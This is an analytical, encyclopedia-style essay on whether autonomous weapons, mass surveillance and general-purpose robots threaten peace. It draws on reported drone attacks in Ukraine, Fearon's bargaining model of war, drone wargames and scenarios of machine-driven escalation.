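# Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and AI-driven robots as threats to peace

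## What the technologies are and what counts as a threat to peace

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and enemy radars, and by 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were testing drones that use machine learning to pick targets on the ground. Some governments, lawyers and AI researchers regard such weapons as a danger to peace as well as to the people they hit. Mass surveillance, the collection and analysis of data on whole populations, raises similar worries because a government can use it against its opponents. General-purpose robots do too, because as they become more skilled they could give people who command no army a means of using physical force.

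### What makes a weapon autonomous

No definition of autonomous weapons has general international agreement, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on American policy (2026), but the main candidates share a central idea. The Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select targets and engage them (apply force to them) without further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The disarmament group Article 36 described such a profile in *Target profiles* (2020) as the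 set of conditions under which a system will apply force.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts who meet in Geneva under a United Nations weapons convention, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention, though states still dispute the wording. Identifying means recognising what a sensed object is, and selecting means choosing that object to attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that people and machine share both tasks even in a fully autonomous weapon. People choose the category of target, such as rocket launchers of a certain type, build the profile and set how close a match must be. The weapon then picks out a particular object as a match, which may be a rocket launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

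A landmine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though it needs no computer. Someone lays and arms it, perhaps years before anyone comes near, and weight on a pressure plate sets it off. That weight is the entire target profile, so a child can match it as well as a soldier can. The Geneva wording fits mines less well, because a pressure plate hardly identifies anything and the negotiators have left themselves room to exclude some types of weapon.

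The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that searches or waits over an area and then crashes into a target. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. According to Sari, the Harpy circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off. The Harpy is autonomous because no person picks the particular radar it attacks. But we can't judge from that label alone how likely a weapon is to hit the wrong thing, since very few civilian objects emit the signal of an air-defence radar, while almost anything heavy enough can set off a mine.

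A drone pilot may mark a truck on a screen and let the drone steer itself into the truck, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC leaves this drone outside its definition because a person chose the target and the software only did the steering. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning that it can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Including groups makes the limits of the category unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether the brigade still chose the targets.

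The remaining case involves an ordinary weapon and a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. An officer looks at a computer-generated list of targets and approves it in a few seconds. Because a person has formally selected the targets, the software's role does not make the weapon that strikes them autonomous. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* treats decision-support systems and autonomous weapons separately, but warns that people over-rely on what decision-support software produces. The hurried officer may well contribute less to the choice of target than the engineers who compiled the Harpy's signal library. This is the case where the definition of an autonomous weapon least matches the concern about losing human judgement, so anyone with that concern has to look beyond the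 weapons that meet the definition.

### Human control before, during and after activation

Commanders can exercise much of their control before they launch a weapon. The Geneva draft lists limits they can set on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out on its own. While the weapon operates, a supervisor may be able to stop it, or it may have a mechanism that switches it off or destroys it. Afterwards, the armed force can investigate, report and punish. This comes too late for anyone hit by mistake, but it can change how the force uses the weapon next time.

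Sources disagree about how much the earlier limits achieve. In a short legal paper, the ICRC (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will strike. The ICRC therefore says that users must be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every possible strike would be lawful across the whole area and period, which they can do only if they keep both small. Sari objects that nobody can verify an object that no sensor has yet detected, so some of the checking must happen after activation. Sari finds a drawback in every way of arranging this. The weapon could make all the judgements itself, but current systems cannot weigh likely harm to civilians against military gain. It could break off whenever an attack would call for a judgement beyond its abilities, but that would make it less useful. It could also hand the question back to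 a person, but that slows the weapon down, and speed is often the reason for having one. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that the machines may have to run at human speed, because human input at earlier stages cannot replace control in use.

Writers usually describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person must choose or approve each target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Pentagon still counts a weapon with a supervisor as autonomous, which seems right, because the usefulness of a veto depends on how much time the supervisor has to use it. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes into view 6 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 20 seconds to notice an impending error in how the ship's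 guns respond.

The phrase "human in the loop" describes very different arrangements. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to Just Security, its operators have still had to make the final call on each target, so a change of procedure alone would make it an autonomous weapon. At the other extreme, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the phrase now covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. American law does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, found that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The policy asks for "appropriate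 levels of human judgment", which American diplomats have defended as deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances. Many critics prefer "meaningful human control", a standard also open to dispute, by which they mean that people must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon attacks.

### Weapon autonomy in use in 2025 and 2026

Until recently most autonomous weapons did narrow jobs. The ICRC's survey of October 2025 found that armed forces generally used them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and almost always with a supervisor who could intervene. Mines were the exception. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the US Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot air-defence battery as long-serving systems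 that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

That pattern has begun to break in Ukraine. The AI that both sides use at scale works only in the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still selected the final groups of targets, although the drones could carry on after losing the signal. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make their drones more autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the ordinary Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone built largely of plywood, depends on a radio link that Ukraine can detect and jam. The autonomous version has no such link, so the defenders have to shoot it down.

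The best-documented attack of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that once close it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found no antennas on the drones from this and similar attacks, but they found small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. The code on these computers was unencrypted, so the investigators could tell what the drones had been trained to recognise.

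This evidence is good but has gaps. The investigators belong to one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed which computer the reporters had photographed, but that computer has many uses. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the photographs show two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. That drone crashed into a wall on its way to a propane tank, and the shrapnel killed people nearby. The deaths therefore came from an autonomous weapon that missed its target, and nobody has shown that it selected a human being. One could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific target group" in the Pentagon's sense and that the weapon was only semi-autonomous. Under the Geneva draft, however, a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

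Other reports have much weaker evidence. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on a Ukrainian drone-maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, for its account of a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten small drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. If true, this is a clearer case than Zaporizhzhia, because the drones attacked people. But AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that the drones sent back no video and had no other link to their operators, so there is no direct record of the attack. Russia deployed its V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says it is autonomous. Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their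 own targets in Crimea, where Meduza found no reports of deaths.

Manufacturers do not always exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the maker, STM, denied that the drone was autonomous. Whether a company claims or denies autonomy, its description of its product is weak evidence of what happened in the field.

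Just Security cites the war in Iran as a case of AI automating or advising on steps before and after a crew aims and fires. That is closer to the example of the officer with the target list than to the Harpy. Both sides in Sudan's civil war also attack with drones, but drone strikes alone are not evidence of autonomy. A person chooses the target for a remotely piloted aircraft and for a one-way drone that flies to typed-in coordinates. To show greater autonomy, investigators would need wreckage, a computer and readable code, as they had in Zaporizhzhia.

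### Surveillance, general-purpose models and robots

Kinds of surveillance differ in who is watched and why. Targeted surveillance starts with a suspicion, as when police tap the phone of someone they think is smuggling arms, often with a judge's permission. In mass surveillance, a state might gather the location of every phone in a city and look for suspects afterwards. Machine learning makes this far more useful because software can search more recordings than any staff of analysts could watch. Military reconnaissance tracks a rival's forces, for instance how many tanks stand near a border or whether missiles have left their depots. These categories can overlap. An army that photographs every resident of an occupied town is conducting mass surveillance even if it files the pictures as military intelligence. They still need separate treatment, because knowing where a rival's tanks are may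 calm a crisis, while a file on every citizen mainly affects what a government can do to its own people.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude. It can answer questions, write software and plan tasks, but it cannot move physical objects by itself. A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine, such as a humanoid, that can do many different physical jobs. Engineers now combine the two, mainly through vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The resulting robots are a dual-use technology, made for civilian purposes but also usable for military or harmful ones. Such a robot can be dangerous even if no one designed it as a weapon. The danger depends on who gives it instructions, what it can lift or carry, and whether its model refuses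 harmful instructions.

### Four meanings of a threat to peace

People who call these technologies a threat to peace may mean that wars will become more frequent. This is the main argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues: if machines replace soldiers, starting a war does a government less political harm because fewer of its own people die. The argument holds even if the weapons make each war less deadly. If they halved the deaths in an average war but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Part of the argument about watching rival forces also concerns the frequency of war, since a state that can see a rival's weakness may be more willing to attack.

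Unintended escalation, by contrast, can happen even when no government wants a war. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict, and machines might cause it during a standoff by misreading a signal or responding to one another faster than people can follow. The relevant concept is crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. Arguments about machine speed and error belong here, as does the other part of the argument about reconnaissance, which concerns whether a better view of a rival's missiles makes a first strike more tempting.

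In an arms race, rivals build weapons because the other side is building them. Even if nobody dies, the race can weaken safeguards, because each side fears that caution will leave it behind. That pressure makes escalation and failed treaties more likely. The United States is clearly preparing for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance issued two months after the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed a command devoted to it. A new command alone does not prove that there is an arms race, because each side must also be reacting to the other.

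Lastly, peace can break down inside a country. A government may use surveillance and armed machines to crush opponents whom its own soldiers might have refused to shoot. For that reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues count weapons that replace soldiers as a threat to representative government. Armed groups, criminals or lone attackers may also obtain the machines. WFUNA's *First Committee of the General Assembly*, a guide to the United Nations committee on disarmament, lists acquisition by terrorists among the risks to international peace and security. The case against mass surveillance is mostly about repression by governments, while the case about general-purpose robots is mostly about their use by people outside government.

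## Whether weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers make war more likely

The argument that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent does not require the machines to malfunction or hit the wrong people. It turns on the deaths they prevent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reason from four premises:

1. Autonomous weapons will replace soldiers in many combat roles, so fewer of the attacker's own people will die.
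2. Fewer deaths will lower the political cost of attacking.
3. Governments that can attack at a lower cost will start more wars.
4. The extra wars can do more harm than the machines prevent in each war.

They grant, for the sake of argument, that civilian casualties will be no higher than in conventional war. They think this is optimistic, but it strengthens their argument, because building a more accurate weapon would not answer it. In their view, a better machine makes the problem worse because it replaces more soldiers.

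The premise that autonomous weapons will replace soldiers is a forecast. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no country yet relied on autonomous weapons for its defence, though they thought this might change within five to ten years. The autonomous drones that Russia and Ukraine were testing in 2026 mainly replace drone pilots, who were already some distance from the target, so they spare few soldiers compared with a machine that could clear a trench or hold a town.

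Whether extra wars would outweigh the lives saved depends on whose deaths the machines prevent. Suppose a typical invasion kills 2,000 of the attacker's soldiers, 4,000 of the defender's and 4,000 civilians. If only the attacker switches to machines and nothing else changes, 8,000 people still die, and wars need to become only a quarter more frequent to cancel the gain. If both armies consist of machines and only the civilians die, wars would have to become two and a half times as frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't estimate how many lives the machines would save or how many wars they would add, so they have shown only that total deaths could rise.

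### Unequal and equal opponents

The argument is simplest when a strong state attacks a weak one. The strong state's machines do the fighting, few of its citizens die, and its voters have less reason to object. They may also know less about the war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that fewer people on the battlefield means fewer witnesses, which makes it easier to hide war crimes and to overrate how well the weapons work.

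The weaker side, however, can no longer hurt the invader in the usual way, by killing its soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect it to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Gartzke (2019) explains why in *Blood and robots*, a work of theory without new data. Destroying a machine only costs its owner the money to build another. But a state that fights with machines also reveals how much it fears casualties, so its enemy may expect that killing a few of its people elsewhere will end the war. Gartzke cites Somalia, where 18 American casualties were enough to make President Clinton withdraw from Mogadishu.

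The assumption about civilian casualties covers only those the machines cause, so attacks on the invader's own cities would add to them. A government that foresees such attacks should weigh that harm when deciding whether to go to war, which would make the war less attractive than it first seemed. The danger is greatest if leaders overlook this risk to their civilians when they count the soldiers they will save.

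Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that equal opponents could start "low intensity" conflicts that then grow. Two navies might let their uncrewed boats fight over a reef because neither expects to lose any lives. Gartzke doubts that such a contest would settle much. The side whose machines lose can refuse to concede, as Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait when only aircraft were attacking him. The winner must then accept modest terms or attack something else, such as the loser's robot factories or its people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to spread widely whatever controls governments place on chips, and many contests that begin unequal may therefore become more equal.

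### Why a cheap war is not automatically a likely war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that lower losses in war do not by themselves imply more wars. War destroys things that the two sides could have kept, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils a war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they fail to agree.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and each side bears a cost, *c*<sub>A</sub> or *c*<sub>B</sub>, expressed as a fraction of the prize's value. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.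 For example, if *p* is 0.6, A's cost is 0.2 and B's is 0.3, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.9. If machines cut A's cost to 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.9, which still leaves many deals that both sides prefer to war.

Now suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, knowing that B's cost is 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.1 to B, so B will give up as much as 0.9 of the territory to avoid it. A demands exactly that, and B gives in. A's own cost does not affect the outcome, so there would be no war even if that cost fell almost to zero, although B would be left with only 0.1 of the territory.

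This changes if A is unsure of B's cost. Suppose A knows only that it is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal odds. B accepts a demand of up to 0.7 if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if it is 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B always accepts and A gets 0.7. If A demands 0.9, half the time B accepts and A gets 0.9, and half the time B fights and A gets the value of a war, 0.6 − *c*<sub>A</sub>. Demanding 0.9 is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.5(0.6 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) on average.

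| A's cost of war | Value of demanding 0.7 | Value of demanding 0.9 | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.7 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either | None or one half |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.9 | One half |

When A's cost is 0.05, it wants 0.9 of the territory and is now willing to risk a war to get it, though it still does not want one. The switch at 0.1 is sudden because B has only two possible costs. Fearon proves, under fairly broad conditions, that when B's cost can take any value in a range, there is always some risk of war once A's cost is low enough. As A's cost falls, its best demand also rises, and the risk of war rises with it.

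B cannot remove the risk by telling A how much it dreads war, because a B that dreads war has every reason to claim that it doesn't. Fearon's example is July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warning. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Gartzke argues that machines make this problem worse. A state that sends soldiers shows that it cares enough to risk their lives. Sending robots shows very little, so the other side learns less about whether to give in. Wars between machines may drag on for the same reason.

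The model supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument, but only under conditions that the argument leaves out. One is that soldiers' deaths make up a large enough share of the cost of war. If A's cost of 0.2 consists of 0.05 for dead soldiers and 0.15 for money, lost trade and retaliation, machines that save every soldier only lower it to 0.15, and A still makes the safe demand. The reduction may be even smaller for a government that cares little about its soldiers.

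It also matters whether the other side has machines. Suppose both do, and every cost in the example falls to a fifth of its old level. A's cost is now 0.04, and B's is 0.02 or 0.06. The safe demand is 0.62. Demanding 0.66 would give A only 0.61 on average, so A makes the safe demand, as it did at the old costs. A gambled earlier because its own cost had fallen while B's might still be high. This result depends on machines narrowing A's uncertainty about B as well as lowering B's costs. If machines instead took 0.05 off each of B's possible costs, A would gamble whenever its own cost was below 0.15.

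Low war costs can also threaten peace between equal opponents, even when neither is uncertain about anything. If striking first improves a state's chances of winning, each side may be unable to trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon shows that no deal holds when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises the probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. The difference is 0.1, so a deal holds if the combined costs are 0.3 but not if they are 0.06. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a case this extreme, and thinks first-strike advantages more often aggravate other causes of war. A state that expects a rival to overtake it has a similar problem, because the rival cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. The lower the costs of war for the declining state, the smaller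 the decline that could make it attack now.

### What remotely piloted drones have shown

Remotely piloted drones already keep their operators out of danger, so they are the nearest thing to a test of whether such weapons make war more likely. Several studies reviewed in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that American presidents, national security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. This fits the claim that leaders risk less political damage when their own soldiers are not in danger. It is weaker evidence that drones cause wars, because someone who prefers to send a drone on a given mission may have supported the mission anyway.

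Research on how casualties affect public support for war is also divided. Some of the studies that Lin-Greenberg cites found that military deaths reduce support for the leaders who backed a war. Others, by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, suggest that the public cares more about a war's aims and its chances of success. If they are right, a government that spares its soldiers gains less freedom than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suppose, because a war that was failing or had unpopular aims would still lack public support.

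In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci accepts that drones may make war easier but argues, citing the Obama administration's drone policies, that the reason may have little to do with concern for anyone's casualties and more to do with domestic and international politics. A drone strike might be easier to order, for example, because it needs less public debate than sending troops. If so, drones could still lead governments to use force more often, but requiring approval for each campaign might do more to prevent this than keeping soldiers on the battlefield.

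Democracies may be especially susceptible to this effect. Scholars often attribute their peacefulness, at least towards one another, to their citizens' interests and norms, including a reluctance to see their soldiers die. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schornig (2012) argue that these interests and norms make uncrewed weapons attractive to democratic leaders, and that relying on such weapons could make democracies more warlike. Their argument gives no comparable reason to expect a dictatorship to become more warlike if it already sends large numbers of soldiers to die.

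Lin-Greenberg's own research concerns what happens after a drone is in the air. It began with 28 people with military experience, split at random into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan a response to a fictional scenario in which a country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the others did.

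The drone teams responded to the attack by proposing diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. But they saw the loss as small. One team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily and accepted more risk, and two of their teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

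Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever the type of aircraft, chance would divide them this neatly only once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses when a drone was lost than when a crewed aircraft was lost, even if the pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference. However, the players and officers were American military personnel, not elected leaders, and no opposing team reacted to their plans.

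Real incidents show a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have been less patient the second time, so these two cases are weaker evidence than the wargames. When Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack. The aircraft had cost $130 million, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war.

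Mild responses can also encourage attacks. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down drones because they expect little retaliation. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes a similar pattern in Europe. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without firing, and neither kind of intrusion led to war.

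Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones lead states to use force in more situations but make each confrontation less likely to escalate. The first finding supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues, while the second undercuts their fear that small conflicts between strong states will widen. The summary of Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) overstates the findings with the claim that they "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. Lin-Greenberg calls the trends probabilistic in the book and warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who feel protected from the consequences of force may use it more.

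### From drones to autonomous weapons

Much of this evidence should also apply to autonomous weapons, because the argument depends on the attacker's soldiers being absent from the battlefield, whether a person or a machine picks the target. Losing an autonomous drone, like losing a remotely piloted Predator, kills no crew. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise argue that the effect on the risk of war would occur even if people kept strict control of the weapons, provided the machines replaced soldiers.

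But the drone studies cover a narrow range of military action. A Predator can watch a border or strike a house, but it can't occupy a city. Gartzke argues that armies have kept people in the line of fire mainly because combat requires so many judgements on the spot, and he expects automation to matter most for ground forces. If machines could make those judgements, a government might consider invasions that it would now reject because of the soldiers it would lose. Studies of downed reconnaissance planes can't show how leaders would behave in that situation. Evidence that drones encourage more small uses of force therefore provides only limited support for predicting more large wars.

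The evidence of restraint has a similar limit. In the wargames, the team choosing a response had lost an unarmed machine. A state whose citizens have died in an attack by machines is in a position closer to that of the teams that had lost a crew. Autonomous weapons could also react to one another too fast for people to intervene, a danger that evidence from remotely piloted aircraft doesn't cover.

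### Machines that deter an invasion

Autonomous weapons can also raise the cost of attacking, because an invader has to move vehicles, ships or troops through places that a defender can fill with cheap machines. In the bargaining example, A gambled on war when its cost was 0.05. If B's defences raise that cost above 0.1, A goes back to the safe demand and there is no war. Fearon also finds that when defending brings a military advantage, there are more deals that neither side is tempted to break by attacking. A small country with too few soldiers to guard its border might gain most from this, and its machines would spare its own people, who did not choose the war.

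This is a strong argument against treating every autonomous weapon as a cause of war. A minefield is autonomous under some definitions, but it cannot capture territory. Mobile weapons are harder to classify, because the same kind of machine can defend a town or help to capture it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief described loitering munitions, and defences against them such as jamming, as critical to his country's war effort. But he also singled out Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that tracks targets by itself, as particularly hard to stop.

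Autonomous defences may discourage conquest more than they discourage raids. A state that wants to govern captured territory must, for now, send people there, and the defender's machines can threaten them. If it only wants to destroy a power station, it can send machines without risking its own people.

The attacker also has to know that the defences work. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them they were wrong, and that Japan would have spoiled its plans by revealing them. A defender that relies on software has the same problem, because a convincing demonstration may teach the enemy how to beat the software.

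Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept part of the argument for deterrence: if an aggressive power refused all limits and built a machine army that nothing else could stop, other countries might have to match it. They consider this far from certain, and meanwhile want armies to use autonomous weapons only alongside a substantial number of their own soldiers. An attacker would then still have to risk the lives of some of its soldiers, but so would a defender who might otherwise have kept them out of danger. Applying the requirement only to forces sent abroad would ease this problem, though a country under attack may also need to strike airfields and missile launchers across its border.

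## Whether machine speed and machine error could start or widen a war

Autonomous weapons might start a war that neither side chose. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that when rival forces are close together, their weapons must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene. Nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' weapons will interact. One side's weapons can therefore respond to a false alarm with a real attack, which triggers a response from the other side's weapons. Each side also fears being slower than the other, so it hands more decisions to machines.

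In the talk *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz focuses on two sources of these risks, faster operations and less human control over battlefield decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers that writers on military AI expect. Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to opponents who both have autonomous weapons, since a chain of automatic responses requires machines on both sides.

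### A border incident

No such war is known, so writers have to imagine one. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* constructs five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. As a simpler example of the argument, suppose two countries, North and South, dispute a river valley, and each keeps armed drones over its own bank with permission to return fire. At sunrise, light flashes off a greenhouse on the southern bank, and a northern drone's software classifies the flash as the flame of a rocket launch.

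| Time after the flash | What the machines do | How a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | A northern drone fires at the greenhouse | Wait to see whether a rocket appears |
| 1 second | Southern drones detect the shot and attack the northern drones | Hold fire, since the South has lost only a greenhouse |
| 20 seconds | Northern launchers strike the base of the southern drones and kill its crew | Refuse to attack a place with people in it |
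| 5 minutes | Both countries' computers report an enemy attack | Call the other government and propose a ceasefire |

A check before the first shot would do the most good, because that is the only point at which neither side has attacked. After that, the southern drones are responding to a real shot, so making them more accurate would not help. The records would also mislead both governments, because the North's would begin with a southern rocket launch and the South's with a northern drone attack.

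The strike on the base matters most for what happens next, because Lin-Greenberg's teams recommended strikes over a lost crew but not over a lost drone. If the northern launchers had needed a person's approval to hit the base, the result would probably have been some wrecked drones and an angry exchange of messages between the two governments. The argument is therefore much stronger for weapons that are allowed to strike inhabited places without a person's approval than for weapons that are only allowed to shoot at other machines.

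### Whether people would be too slow

The usual limits on area, duration and targets could prevent some of this. The North could let its drones dodge but not shoot, or let them shoot only at drones that cross the river. But it might then lose its whole swarm while an officer is still deciding. Altmann and Sauer call this a "use-them-or-lose-them" situation and expect armies to accept a human delay only where it would not mean defeat or the loss of the weapons.

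The limits that governments have discussed were mostly designed to protect people, not to prevent machines from starting or widening a war. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and others wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and restrict the weapons' targets to objects, while Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits. Keeping the weapons away from civilians would save lives, but it would not keep two fleets of armed drone boats apart in a strait with no civilians. A rule against targeting people would have helped in the river valley only if it also covered buildings with people inside.

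Automatic air defences are the best evidence against the argument, because they have reacted faster than people for decades without starting a war. Altmann and Sauer reply that these weapons are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits and fire at incoming missiles or shells. Their mistakes are also less provocative, because firing at a missile that isn't there usually just wastes ammunition, while firing at its supposed launcher hits another country. Some advanced defences already target the source of incoming fire, and the good record of weapons that only intercept missiles is weak evidence that these are safe.

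### Testing an encounter between two machines

Armed forces test their weapons and have strong reasons to want them to work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives this as a main objection to the more pessimistic forecasts, and adds that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. But each army can test only its own systems. It can guess how the enemy's software will behave, but it won't have the current version, which the enemy has good reason to keep secret.

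Altmann and Sauer take two examples from commerce. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million within weeks because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. If, for example, one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less, the price rises by more than a quarter every round, even though each rule makes sense on its own. Testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal the problem. In the second example, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed computer trading helped drive American share prices down sharply until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading.

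No authority can halt two armies at once the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. Fighting is also slower than automated trading, because drones have to fly to their targets, and they will run out of ammunition, whereas a pricing program can keep changing a number indefinitely. Runaway fighting between two small drone swarms would therefore soon end. Whether it led to a larger war would depend on what other weapons the machines could call on, or on how the two governments responded.

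### False alarms and the people who catch them

During the Cold War and afterwards, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false reports of nuclear attacks. The causes, according to Altmann and Sauer, ranged from sunlight reflected off clouds to training tapes accidentally fed into the system. Each time, people checked and held back, which they had time to do because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an American attack.

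A fair comparison would set machines against people who judge badly as well as people like Petrov. Human leaders can panic, and they misread signals, as German leaders did in July 1914. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a machine feels no fear and doesn't need to protect its own life, so its programmers could make it wait before it returns fire. That would remove one cause of human error, but it would also give up some of the speed that makes the weapon attractive, so it is doubtful whether armies would program their weapons this way in a crisis.

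Even very reliable machines can produce many false alarms if there are enough of them. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 drones in the air all year and each mistakes something harmless for an attack once in a million flying hours. Together they fly 8.76 million hours, so the country can expect about nine false alarms a year. If people review every alarm and catch nine in ten of the mistakes, about one a year will still lead to a shot.

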